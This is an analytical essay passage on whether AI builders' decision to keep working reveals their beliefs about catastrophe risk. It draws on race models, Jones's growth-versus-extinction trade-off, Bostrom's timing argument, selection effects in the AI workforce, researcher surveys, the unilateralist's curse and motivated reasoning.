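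Their formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence can be built. A pause by both states is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, a state should pause even if the other does not. Pausing alone can make sense in this model because the state that pauses still has about an 18% chance of building superintelligence first, and would then do so safely. Its pause lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, which is worthwhile if the loss is large enough.

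Someone could use this to defend inferring builders' beliefs from their conduct. They could argue that extinction is surely more than nine times as bad as winning is good, so builders who don't pause can't believe in a 15% risk. But the argument assumes that a builder who slows down still has a fair chance of winning with a perfectly safe system. A builder who believes that a pause would hand the lead to a careless rival is again in the situation of Tan's race. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium "currently appears limited", though they expect it to grow as governments become more afraid of loss of control.

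The models in which restraint requires trust are also less reassuring than they seem. In those of Abraham and colleagues and of Katzke and Futerman, racing and restraint are both stable. Two players can be certain that racing is terribly dangerous and prefer to stop, yet keep racing because each expects the other to. An outsider who saw them racing would learn that they don't trust each other, but not how large they think the danger is.

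All of these models describe governments, and companies may behave differently. There are more than two leading companies, and none of them can sign a treaty. Tan expects the cancellation effect to persist with more players, while Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to make a pause harder.

### How much risk the prize could be worth

A builder with no rivals might still accept a high risk if the reward were big enough. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calculates how much extinction risk a planner acting for everyone should accept in return for faster growth. He supposes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average of the past 150 years, and that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone.

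He values a year of life at $250,000, roughly six times what an average American consumes in a year. A 1% chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, and a 10% gain outweighs that loss, so the planner uses the AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

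How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). At γ = 1, known as log utility, doubling your income always adds the same amount to your well-being. At γ = 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit, however rich you become.

| γ | Years of using AI | Consumption at the end | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
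| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% above today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% above today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the planner refuses to use the AI at all, for every value of γ in the table. The danger then costs as much as 12% of consumption, which is more than growth adds. Jones says he made up both yearly risks for illustration.

All three planners in the table agree completely about the danger, and all three start using the AI. In the first year, a planner who will stop after accepting a 2% risk of extinction behaves the same way as one who will go on to accept 33%.

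Jones's model can help us infer a builder's beliefs from her conduct. If we knew that she had the preferences he assumes, expected 10% growth and had no rivals, we could conclude from her decision to continue that she puts the yearly risk below about 1.7%, because the most she should accept is 10% divided by six. The model also suggests that rich people should be more cautious than poor ones, since they have less to gain from further consumption. A billionaire founder who continues at a high risk therefore can't be doing it to consume more. Either she thinks the risk is low, or she expects others to build anyway, or she wants something money can't buy.

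A longer life is an obvious candidate. Jones finds that the planner becomes much more willing to gamble if AI also leads to technologies that extend life, because years of life, unlike consumption, don't lose their value as people get richer. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose earlier work did much to spread the fear of superintelligence, bases his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) on this kind of gain. He now compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", since everyone now alive will eventually die and a superintelligence might cure aging.

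The break-even formula shows why this argument can justify very high risks. Suppose a woman expects to live 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,000 more with it, and cares only about the number of years. If stopping carries no risk, g/G is 40/1,000 and her break-even risk is 96%. Bostrom's more careful models allow for safety research that improves with time, people who value distant years less, and extra years that each add less value than the one before. He still concludes that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting".

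The conclusion covers only people who exist now. In a preface to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that he left out the perspective of minimizing the risk to humanity's survival, and that anyone deciding what is best overall would have to consider it. People who care about future generations have a reason for delay that his models don't include. Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. His objection is moral, and a builder could accept Bostrom's reasoning even if Haggstrom is right.

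A builder who accepted a large risk for the sake of a cure for aging would be hard to tell apart from one who saw no danger. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes the strategy that Bostrom favors for many settings of his models, which is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. Until that pause, both builders would work as fast as they could.

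### Low probability or low weight

Even if you could vary a builder's reward and find the exact point at which she switches between continuing and stopping, you couldn't work out how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

Two builders can make the same choice about whether to continue even if one thinks catastrophe is 25 times as likely as the other does. Suppose each gains some reward if AI turns out well and suffers a loss if it doesn't. The first thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1% and counts it as a loss of 990 units. The second thinks the chance is 25% and counts it as a loss of 30. The gamble is worth taking for the first if 0.99 times the reward is more than 0.01 × 990, and for the second if 0.75 times the reward is more than 0.25 × 30. Both conditions are met only when the reward is above 10, so the two builders make the same choice at every level of reward.

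Economists usually get around this by offering bets. If you would pay up to 25 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar when it rains, you presumably think the chance of rain is about 25%. The method assumes that a dollar is worth as much to you in the rain as in the sunshine. It becomes unreliable when the value of a prize depends on what has happened, which economists call state-dependent utility. It fails completely for extinction. Nobody would be alive to spend the winnings, so someone certain of extinction would pay nothing for the ticket, just like someone certain of safety.

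Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind's 1983 paper *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* addresses this problem. When utility depends on the state, a person's choices alone don't determine a unique set of probabilities. The paper therefore adds information about what the person would choose if the probabilities were set at given figures. If you know what a builder would do at a known risk of 1%, 5% or 20%, you can work out how heavily she weighs a catastrophe, and then infer her own risk estimate from her actual choice.

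Nobody can vary the real risk of extinction to see when a builder would stop, so you would have to ask her. But the purpose of using revealed preference is to avoid relying on what people say. A skeptic who distrusts what builders say about the risk has no better reason to trust what they say about how much risk would make them stop.

Economists who infer preferences usually assume that people choose sensibly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) shows that the problem is worse without that assumption. You can't learn both what a person wants and how well she pursues it from her behavior alone, because many combinations fit the same behavior perfectly. A chess player who loses may want to win and be bad at it, or want to lose and be good at it. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem,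 because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that absurd explanations can be about as simple as the true one. You also need assumptions about people that their behavior doesn't supply.

We can usually infer people's beliefs from their conduct because we know what they want. We know that chess players want to win, and we assume that a man who walks around the ice on a pond wants to stay dry. The insider argument similarly assumes that builders want themselves and others to live, and that they act sensibly on that wish. This is a reasonable assumption about most people, but whether it holds for AI builders depends on their motives, which some of them have discussed.

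### The motives that researchers give

The journalist Jasmine Sun has been interviewing researchers at the leading AI companies, usually off the record. In June 2026 she told Zershaaneh Qureshi that some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, some believe the technology is coming whatever they do, and some want to secure their own future in case AI creates a "permanent underclass" of people whose work nobody needs.

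Each of these changes a different part of the break-even formula. An optimist may have a low a, as the insider argument supposes, but she may instead have a high G, in which case she could accept a large risk. Someone who thinks AI is inevitable has a b close to a, so the danger hardly affects her choice. For someone who fears the underclass, g is small, because surviving without a stake in AI would be a poor life. That fear seems real. When Sun asked researchers what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all admitted that they had no idea and expected few jobs to be left.

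Musk has openly expressed the belief in inevitability. In June 2025 he said that he used to drag his feet on AI, until he realized that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and decided that he would rather take part than watch. If Anyone Builds It quotes this along with his remark that even if the result turned out badly for humanity, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". He also said that AI would most likely be good. But the formula assumes that a catastrophe has zero value to the builder, and Musk places some value on being alive to see one.

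A few people in the field go much further. Sun recalls a man at a conference workshop who said his real worry was a future in which "the monkeys are still running the show", by which he meant humans. Another influential figure told her he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. If Anyone Builds It gives two older examples. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly called Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital life. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI by reward, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all and succeeded us.

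Indifference of this kind can greatly raise the break-even risk. Suppose a builder without rivals values a good future with AI at 100 and a future without it at 60. If human extinction is worth zero to him, g/G is 0.6 and his break-even risk is 40%. If he instead values a world of thriving machines without people at 50, continuing could gain him 40 or lose him 10. His break-even risk is then 80%, so he could believe that AI will probably kill everyone and still want to build it.

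Sun doesn't think this view is common inside the AI companies. She gives no counts for the motives, and she talked to friends and acquaintances as well as strangers, so her interviews can't show what share of researchers has each motive or how often worried builders continue.

Yudkowsky and Soares, who also know many of the builders, think calculated self-interest explains only part of the builders' conduct. They think many builders have never felt the belief they express. An executive can put the chance of catastrophe at 20% and never picture his friends and their children dead, so the number doesn't affect what he does. If this is right, you can't infer from his conduct that his true estimate is low, because no single estimate guides both what he says and what he does. Yudkowsky and Soares also distrust the reason builders now give most readily, that China will build superintelligence if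 they don't. They point out that nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began, and that people who believed it would at least have raised the idea of a treaty.

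## Who becomes a builder, and who decides to proceed

The people who build AI are a self-selected group among those who understand it. A researcher who expects a catastrophe may turn down a job at an AI company, or take it and later leave, while a colleague who sees little danger has no such reason to stay away. The staff of these companies could therefore be calmer than the rest of the field even if nothing they saw at work had reassured them. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the thing you want to measure, in this case how worried people are, also influences whom you observe.

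### How worry filters the workforce

Suppose 1,000 researchers have the skills to work at an AI company, and half of them think the risk of catastrophe is high. Suppose also that 40% of the worried half take a job there and keep it, as do 90% of the others. The company ends up with 200 worried people and 450 unworried ones, so 31% of its staff are worried. Among the 350 researchers who stayed away or left, 86% are worried.

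The whole gap between 50% and 31% comes from who took the job, since nobody in this example has learned anything about AI or changed their mind. An outsider who polled the staff might wrongly conclude that people who see the most advanced models find them reassuring.

You could undo the distortion if you knew the two rates. The filter multiplies the odds that a researcher is worried by 40/90, so multiplying the company's odds of 200 to 450 by 90/40 recovers the original even odds. Without the rates, you can't tell a field with many worried researchers and a strong filter from one with fewer worried researchers and no filter, because both can produce a company in which 31% are worried.

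The filter can also favor worried researchers. Some founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had voiced fears about AI before they started those companies, and founders like these attract people who want to make AI safe. If 60% of the worried researchers in the example joined such a company and only 30% of the unworried did, 67% of its employees would be worried, and a poll of the staff would overstate the share of worried researchers in the field.

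Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, went through both filters. He joined partly because of the company's reputation for safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'*. He left after concluding that even earnest safety work can't make it responsible to develop human-level AI unless governments step in or the whole industry slows down. His resignation removed a worried employee from any later poll of Anthropic's staff.

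Some people leave AI companies in protest for reasons other than fear of extinction. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes two resignations in one week of February. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, warned that "the world is in peril" but didn't specify why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising strategy and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. To measure how strongly fear of catastrophe leads people to quit, you would need to compare how often worried and unworried staff leave, but the news rarely covers departures of unworried staff.

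The filter probably differs from company to company, since their leaders give recruits very different signals. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025) compares how openly the companies and their leaders discuss extreme risks. Anthropic has published several articles on the subject, some with quantitative evidence. Google DeepMind's leaders discuss it regularly in interviews, but the leaders of its parent company, Google, do not. DeepSeek, a Chinese builder, and its leaders don't discuss it at all. Beijing has told DeepSeek not to talk to the media without approval, so their silence doesn't show that they are unworried.

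### What surveys of researchers show

If working in industry strongly attracted or repelled worried people, you would expect researchers in companies and universities to give different risk estimates. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, made this comparison in the largest survey of its kind. In October 2023 they contacted people who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 replied, about 15% of those they reached. They put one of three questions about extinction to each person who answered this part of the survey:

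| The respondent gave the probability that... | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| future AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| humans' inability to control future AI causes such an outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| future AI causes such an outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median was 5% in both universities and industry, which doesn't support the idea that industry as a whole filters researchers strongly in either direction. But this is weak evidence about the companies that matter here, because "industry" covers every firm whose staff publish research, and few of those firms train the most capable systems. A median can also stay the same while the share of very worried people changes. Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, so the even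 split in the example of 1,000 researchers is plausible.

The estimates depend on how the question is worded. The median estimate was higher for extinction through loss of control than for extinction from AI advances in general, although the general question includes loss of control. Grace and colleagues also mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

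Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers suspect the survey is slanted toward alarm. It adds that AI Impacts, which runs the survey, gets part of its money from groups that promote effective altruism, a movement known for its pessimism about AI. Katja Grace, who has led the survey four times, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underestimate how robust it is because they misunderstand it. Her team kept the invitations vague so that worried people would be no more likely than others to respond, offered most people $50 to take part, and found no sign of a large response bias. Slanted questions would presumably affect respondents at universities and companies alike, so they wouldn't explain why the two groups' medians match.

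A survey at a public event at Harvard University shows how much selection can shift an estimate. Beforehand, the audience answered a question adapted from one that Grace's team put to 1,321 researchers. The audience's median answer fell between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to come. The format also differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys. Still, if people who choose to attend a talk can have such different views from the researchers, people who choose to work for a particular employer might also have unusual views.

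Surveys of the builders' staff are scarce. *Existential risk from AI survey results*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers people at OpenAI, DeepMind and several research groups outside the companies. One commenter found its estimates notably higher than several others he had collected. But the survey went to people who worked on the long-term effects of AI. They probably chose that work because the dangers worried them, so we can't infer from their answers what the engineers who train the models think.

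The best recent figures from outside the companies are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Between May 19 and June 10 of that year, the institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. If AI progresses rapidly and can match the best humans by 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08%, 1% and 2%.

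Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the chance that every human will die within ten years at more than 10%. That is a far worse outcome in a much shorter time, so he is much more worried than the median expert. The institute's summary gives no separate figures for the staff of AI companies, so we can't tell from it whether he is typical of them.

### Whether senior staff are more worried

Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks said that more senior staff are generally more concerned, though Fortune (2026) notes that he was speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. If he is right, this counts against the insider argument, which depends on the best-informed people being the least worried.

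Senior staff may be more worried because of what they have learned, in which case their worry is evidence about AI. But the pattern could also come from hiring alone. A company might hire 100 people in its early years, 80% of them worried about AI, and 900 more after it becomes rich and famous, 30% of them worried. If the early recruits end up running the company, its senior staff will be far more worried than its junior staff, even though nobody has changed their mind.

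Grace and colleagues faced the same difficulty. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. Thinking about it may have made them more worried, but worried people may also think about it more. On a related question, 71% of those who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who hadn't. Those figures are hard to trust, because the paper also reports a median of 5% for both groups on that question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%.

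If worried people tend to quit, those who stay long enough to become senior should be calmer than new recruits. So if Marks is right, something outweighs that effect, either what people learn at work or how worried they were when they joined. You could find out which by following the same employees over several years. Someone who became worried on the job is much better evidence of danger than someone who arrived worried. Without such a study, Marks's claim is the impression of one man who works on safety and probably knows his worried colleagues better than the others.

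The evidence that many staff are uneasy is firmer. The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”* reports that more than 1,000 research staff at leading AI companies signed a letter urging Washington to back international work on ways to control how fast automated AI development advances. People can sign such a letter without putting a number on the risk, and we can't work out what share of staff signed without knowing how many had the chance. But the letter makes it hard to assume that everyone who stays at an AI company is confident in its safety.

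### The unilateralist's curse

A company can employ many worried people and still build a dangerous technology, because its leaders make the decision. Similarly, if several companies are able to build the technology, only one has to be willing for it to be built.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies what happens when any one of several people can take a step that affects everybody. It gives the example of Thomas Austin, who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, when there were virtually none in the wild. He thought a few rabbits "could do little harm", but they multiplied and became a national plague. Many other people could have released rabbits and hadn't, but their restraint couldn't prevent the plague once Austin had released his.

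Bostrom and his co-authors call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When each person acts on their own judgment, the one who most overrates a step decides for everyone, so people take harmful steps too often. The idea comes from the winner's curse in auctions. When several oil companies bid for a field worth about the same to all of them, their estimates may be right on average, but the company with the highest estimate wins and probably pays too much.

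The model behind the curse is short. A project has a true value V for the common good, which is negative if the project is harmful. Each of N agents estimates V with a random error, independent of everyone else's, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is below x, an agent correctly holds back from a harmful project with probability F(−V). All N hold back with probability F(−V) multiplied by itself N times, so:

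chance that someone goes ahead = 1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose a project is harmful, with a true value of V = −1, and agents estimate that value with independent errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly goes ahead 16% of the time. With five agents, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58%. With ten it is 82%, and with twenty it is 97%.

The agents in this model are unselfish, and their estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. But the highest of the five estimates, not the average, determines whether the project goes ahead. It exceeds the project's true value by an average of 1.16, which is enough to make a project worth −1 look slightly worthwhile. Adding more agents makes the average estimate more accurate but pushes the highest one further above the true value.

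### What an observer learns from who builds

The same model shows how much you can infer from the fact that a technology is under construction. Suppose you think a project is equally likely to be good (V = +1) or harmful (V = −1), and that five agents are able to carry it out. The table shows how different observations change those even odds:

| What you observe | Odds that the project is good |
|---|---|
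| At least one of the five goes ahead | 1.7 to 1 |
| All five go ahead | about 4,200 to 1 |
| Four go ahead and one declines | 149 to 1 |
| Three go ahead and two decline | 5.3 to 1 |
| Two go ahead and three decline | 1 to 5.3 |
| One goes ahead and four decline | 1 to 149 |

At least one agent goes ahead almost every time if the project is good, and 58% of the time if it is harmful. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.7, so the fact that somebody is building the technology is very weak evidence that it is good.

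The insider argument looks strongest when all five agents build. Each agent is 5.3 times as likely to go ahead if the project is good as if it is bad, and multiplying the five ratios together gives about 4,200. That multiplication is valid only if the five made their judgments independently.

AI companies don't judge independently, since they share research and staff and watch one another. If all five agents shared half of the variance in their errors, their unanimous decision would favor a good project by about 40 to 1 instead of 4,200 to 1. If they shared the whole error, five decisions would provide no more evidence than one, which favors a good project by 5.3 to 1.

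The table also shows why you need to know who declined. Each agent who considers the project and declines cancels out the evidence from one who goes ahead. If five companies build AI and five others could have built it but decided it would do more harm than good, the evidence is evenly balanced.

The people who decline are hard to count. Bostrom and colleagues cite Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction and cause an explosion of unprecedented power. At first he vowed to tell no one, and they think it plausible that other physicists did the same. He changed his mind when war broke out, because the Germans were probably working on a bomb, and he started Britain's atomic bomb project by confiding in colleagues. Someone who learned of the project could have counted the physicists who joined it, but not those who had made the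 same discovery and kept quiet.

Some people who decide against building AI never become able to build it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this problem in discussing a vote among everyone able to carry out a project. Some people may lack the means only because they decided early on that the project was a bad idea, and leaving them out would tilt the vote toward going ahead. An observer who counts only the leading AI companies makes the same mistake. In the example of 1,000 researchers, 300 of the 500 worried ones are missing from the company for this kind of reason.

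A skeptic can fairly reply that most organizations that don't build advanced AI lack the money, chips or talent, so their absence is no evidence of danger. The five builders should be weighed only against those who could have built it, or could have become able to, but held back because they thought it harmful. Nobody has a list of them, so nobody can say whether there are none or, say, five.

Even a reliable count would show only whether builders think the technology is worth having. In the model, V combines all of a project's benefits and harms, so a builder with a high break-even risk could estimate that V is positive and still believe that a catastrophe is quite likely.

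### How a careful builder would correct for the curse

Experienced bidders deal with the winner's curse by bidding less than they think the item is worth, which economists call bid shading. An earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), derives a similar rule for people who could act alone.

Suppose you are one of four agents, and you estimate the project's value at +0.5. Your decision matters only if the other three decline, since otherwise the project goes ahead whatever you do. If three agents with information as good as yours have all declined, the project is probably worse than you thought.

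The right correction depends on the number of agents. In the working paper's model, the values of projects follow a bell curve centered on zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the agents' errors have the same standard deviation. With two agents, each should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value is above 0.54. With four, the threshold rises to 1.

The stricter rule blocks harmful projects much more often than good ones. If V is −1, four agents who use a threshold of zero carry out the harmful project 50% of the time, compared with 9% for a threshold of 1. If V is +1, the higher threshold lowers the chance that the good project goes ahead only from nearly 100% to 94%.

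This correction would also make the agents' conduct more informative. When four agents use a threshold of zero, the fact that at least one goes ahead favors a good project by only 2 to 1. If you knew that they all used a threshold of 1, the same fact would favor it by nearly 11 to 1. The builders' decision to continue is therefore more reassuring if they have made the correction. A builder who goes ahead because she thinks her rivals are reckless has a different reason from the one in the model, and she may never have asked whether she is simply the most optimistic person in the field.

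Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can do this calculation in practice, because they would need to know how many others could act and how inaccurate everyone's estimates tend to be. They suggest simpler habits with a similar effect, under a general rule they call the principle of conformity. People who could act alone might share their information, obey existing institutions or hold a vote. In the five-agent example with V = −1, a majority vote would cut the chance that the harmful project goes ahead from 58% to 3%.

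### Critics of the curse

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong accepts the mathematics of the curse but doubts that it does much damage where society already has ways to catch mistakes. He argues that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on to the next stage of development, even if more cautious chemists would not, because later tests exist to screen out dangerous drugs. Markets likewise benefit from overly optimistic entrepreneurs, since most of their failures do little harm to anyone else.

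He thinks the curse matters most in three kinds of situation: where there is a small chance of an extreme disaster, where regulation is weak, and where the technology is new. He gives future AI as an example of all three.

Governments could change this by controlling which systems companies release. In the Forecasting Research Institute's mid-2026 survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, but both had already been released. A control on public release also comes too late if the danger arises while a company is training a system or using it internally.

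A more sweeping objection is that acting alone usually does good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists people who defied the majority and were right, such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged his colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped slaves escape. It argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, including loyalty to friends and the threat of punishment, so a principle of conforming more would hold back progress.

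Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress, and that universal conformity might not have improved history. But they suspect that we remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. They add that the unilateralist's curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority, but could still be dangerous in fields where that deference has faded.

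Readers of the essay raised two further problems. One was that a good average record is little comfort when some technologies could kill everyone. Machine guns would have come slightly later if their inventor had held back, but a mistake with one of these technologies can't be undone. The other was that the best-known examples don't fit the model, which assumes that everyone wants the same thing and disagrees only about how to get it. The officials who kept the Pentagon Papers secret weren't honestly judging the common good, so their disagreement with Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked them, wasn't just a difference in estimates.

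Even if the objection is right about history, it has limited force for judging the risk from AI. If most bold projects turn out well, that is a reason to start with a more favorable view of any new one. But the fact that somebody is pursuing a project would still be weak evidence in its favor, because in the model somebody usually goes ahead with a harmful project too.

### Where AI departs from the model

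The agents in the model care only about the common good. AI builders also stand to gain money and influence, and Marks names commercial incentives as one reason they continue, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026). Suppose private gain makes up for mild harm, so each of the five agents goes ahead with any project whose value they estimate to be above −1. A project with a true value of −1 then goes ahead 97% of the time. A unanimous decision to go ahead also becomes weaker evidence that the project is good. Even if the agents judge independently, it favors a good project by about 29 to 1, instead of 4,200 to 1.

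The model also assumes that each agent decides once, whereas AI companies decide again with every new system. If five agents considered the same harmful project three times and made fresh errors each time, the chance that at least one would go ahead would rise from 58% to 93%. Repetition can also reduce the risk, because builders can learn from what earlier systems did. But they would learn little about the danger if Hubinger is right that it lies in superintelligence and not in present models, because you would then expect a long run of harmless releases whether or not the final step is fatal.

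Rivalry is the most serious departure from the model, in which an agent's estimate of the project doesn't change when somebody else goes ahead. AI builders believe they are racing against less responsible developers, which is the other reason Marks gives for why they continue. Each therefore has to decide whether to leave the technology to a rival. Rotblat reasoned in much the same way about the Germans, and he later left the American bomb project after deciding he had overestimated the threat from them.

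Rivalry can lead a whole industry to build when only one company is optimistic. Suppose the most optimistic of five companies starts to build, and the other four think the project is harmful but follow because they don't trust the leader. An observer who sees all five building may take this for the 4,200 to 1 case. But if the others would always follow, the observer has learned only that at least one of the five was willing to start, which favors a good project by 1.7 to 1.

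## How incentives shape what builders believe

The unilateralist's curse applies even if builders' errors are random. But a builder's income, friendships and self-respect can depend on what she believes about AI, and her errors then tend to favor beliefs that benefit her. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. It produces incentive-driven beliefs, which people hold sincerely but would hold less firmly, or not at all, if they gained nothing by them.

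Suppose an executive privately puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% but tells reporters it is 2%. She is lying, and a leaked email might expose her. Now suppose a colleague would have said 20% if she had stayed at her university, but after five years at the company she has come to believe it is 2%. She gives reporters and her husband the same figure and plans her life around it. An investigator who read all her emails would find nothing to contradict her.

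Using revealed preference, you can correctly infer from the colleague's continued work that she thinks the risk is low. But you can't conclude that the risk is low, because she would probably have come to think so whether or not it was.

The two-link calculation shows how much this matters. If a builder was a fair judge of the risk, learning that she thought it was low reduced the probability that it is high from 50% to 33%. Now suppose that 70% of the builders who would otherwise worry talk themselves out of it, whether the risk is high or low. The probability that a builder is worried falls from 0.6 to 0.18 if the risk is high, and from 0.2 to 0.06 if it is low. Learning that she sincerely thinks the risk is low then reduces the probability that it is high only to 47%. Even if Dean Baker were right that worried builders almost always stop, seeing her continue would reduce that probability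 only to 47%, instead of the earlier 35%.

In this example, the worry of a builder whose incentives favor calm is still as strong evidence as before. It is three times as likely when the risk is high as when it is low, so it raises the probability that the risk is high to 75%. But this holds only if the incentives do favor calm, which is far from certain at AI companies.

### How people reach the conclusion they want

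In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) argues from a large body of experiments that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept it only if they succeed. Their wishes affect which reasons they look for and which they test, but they don't notice this and so keep an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase Kunda borrows.

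Part of the bias comes from how people search for evidence. In one experiment that Kunda describes, researchers led some students to believe that introverts do better and others that extraverts do. When asked to recall episodes from their own lives, the students who thought introverts do better recalled more introverted memories, and recalled them sooner. In a related experiment, extraverts who had heard introversion praised wanted to see themselves as introverted, and they rated themselves as less extraverted, but still as extraverts.

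People also examine unwelcome evidence more harshly. Kunda asked men and women to read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it found the article less convincing than women who drank little. She found no such difference among men, who had presumably heard the same things about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article. She also found no such difference among women when the article described the risks as mild.

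In another study, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read one piece of research suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found more fault with the research it disliked, citing legitimate concerns such as small samples or missing controls. An AI researcher is right to ask whether an alarming safety test used too few trials, but if she never asks this about reassuring tests, she will end up too calm even though each of her criticisms is sound.

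People may forget what they can't explain away. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) describes an experiment in which people answered four questions from an IQ test. Two months later they saw the questions again, with the answers, and had a financial incentive to remember how they had done. They were six times as likely to remember a wrong answer as right as they were to remember a right answer as wrong. The researchers had also added two new questions, and 56% of the subjects "remembered" answering these correctly, compared with 9% who "remembered" getting them wrong.

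Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which people who were good with numbers and inclined to reflect before answering made fewer self-serving errors on neutral questions, but more on politically charged ones such as climate change and gun control. People who reason well are also good at finding reasons for what they want to believe. The insider argument relies on builders being unusually able and well informed, but their ability may not protect them from self-serving beliefs.

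### The trade-off between comfort and accuracy

In Bénabou and Tirole's model of belief, a person receives good or bad news and either accepts it or finds a way not to. She lives with the resulting belief for a while and makes decisions based on it, until the truth comes out and she faces the results. Accepting bad news helps her decide better but means living with grim prospects, while denying it keeps her more comfortable until then. She therefore gains by deceiving herself when the comfort is worth more to her than what she will lose by deciding badly.

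A builder has three ways to avoid believing that AI is dangerous. She can avoid the evidence, like the many people at risk of Huntington's disease who refuse a free and accurate test. She can see the evidence but fail to draw the conclusion. Or she can act as if all were well and take her own behavior as proof, like a sick man who pushes himself through hard exercise to show that nothing is wrong. A builder who does this is making the insider argument to herself, that AI can't be that dangerous because she wouldn't still be working on it if it were.

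The model predicts that people deceive themselves more when being wrong does them little harm. Voting is the usual example, since one voter's mistaken opinion almost never changes who wins. Many AI employees are in a similar position. An engineer might be able to lower the risk from 20% to 19.99% by resigning. If she wrongly convinces herself that there is no danger and stays, her error adds one chance in 10,000 to her risk of dying and saves her from years of dread. For a chief executive whose decision could change the risk by five percentage points, the same error would add 500 times as much to that risk.

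Executives also have more to lose by admitting the danger, so they may not see it more clearly. In the model, people who hold an asset they can't easily sell have a stronger motive to believe in whatever makes it valuable, and the motive grows with the size of the holding. One experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite randomly assigned people to be "farmers" or "bakers" and asked them to forecast the price at which they would later trade. Each group forecast prices that suited it, and the forecasts varied with the amount of money at stake.

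Denial can also spread. When a company gets bad news about a project that could end in disaster, everyone who ignores the news and carries on makes the disaster worse for the others. That makes the news more painful to accept, so the others have more reason to ignore it too. Bénabou and Tirole call this "Mutually Assured Delusion". They expect it to be more likely when people share a common fate that is hard to escape, and when the bad outcome is rare but terrible. They also expect top managers' views to spread to the people below them, because those managers' decisions have the most effect on everyone else's future.

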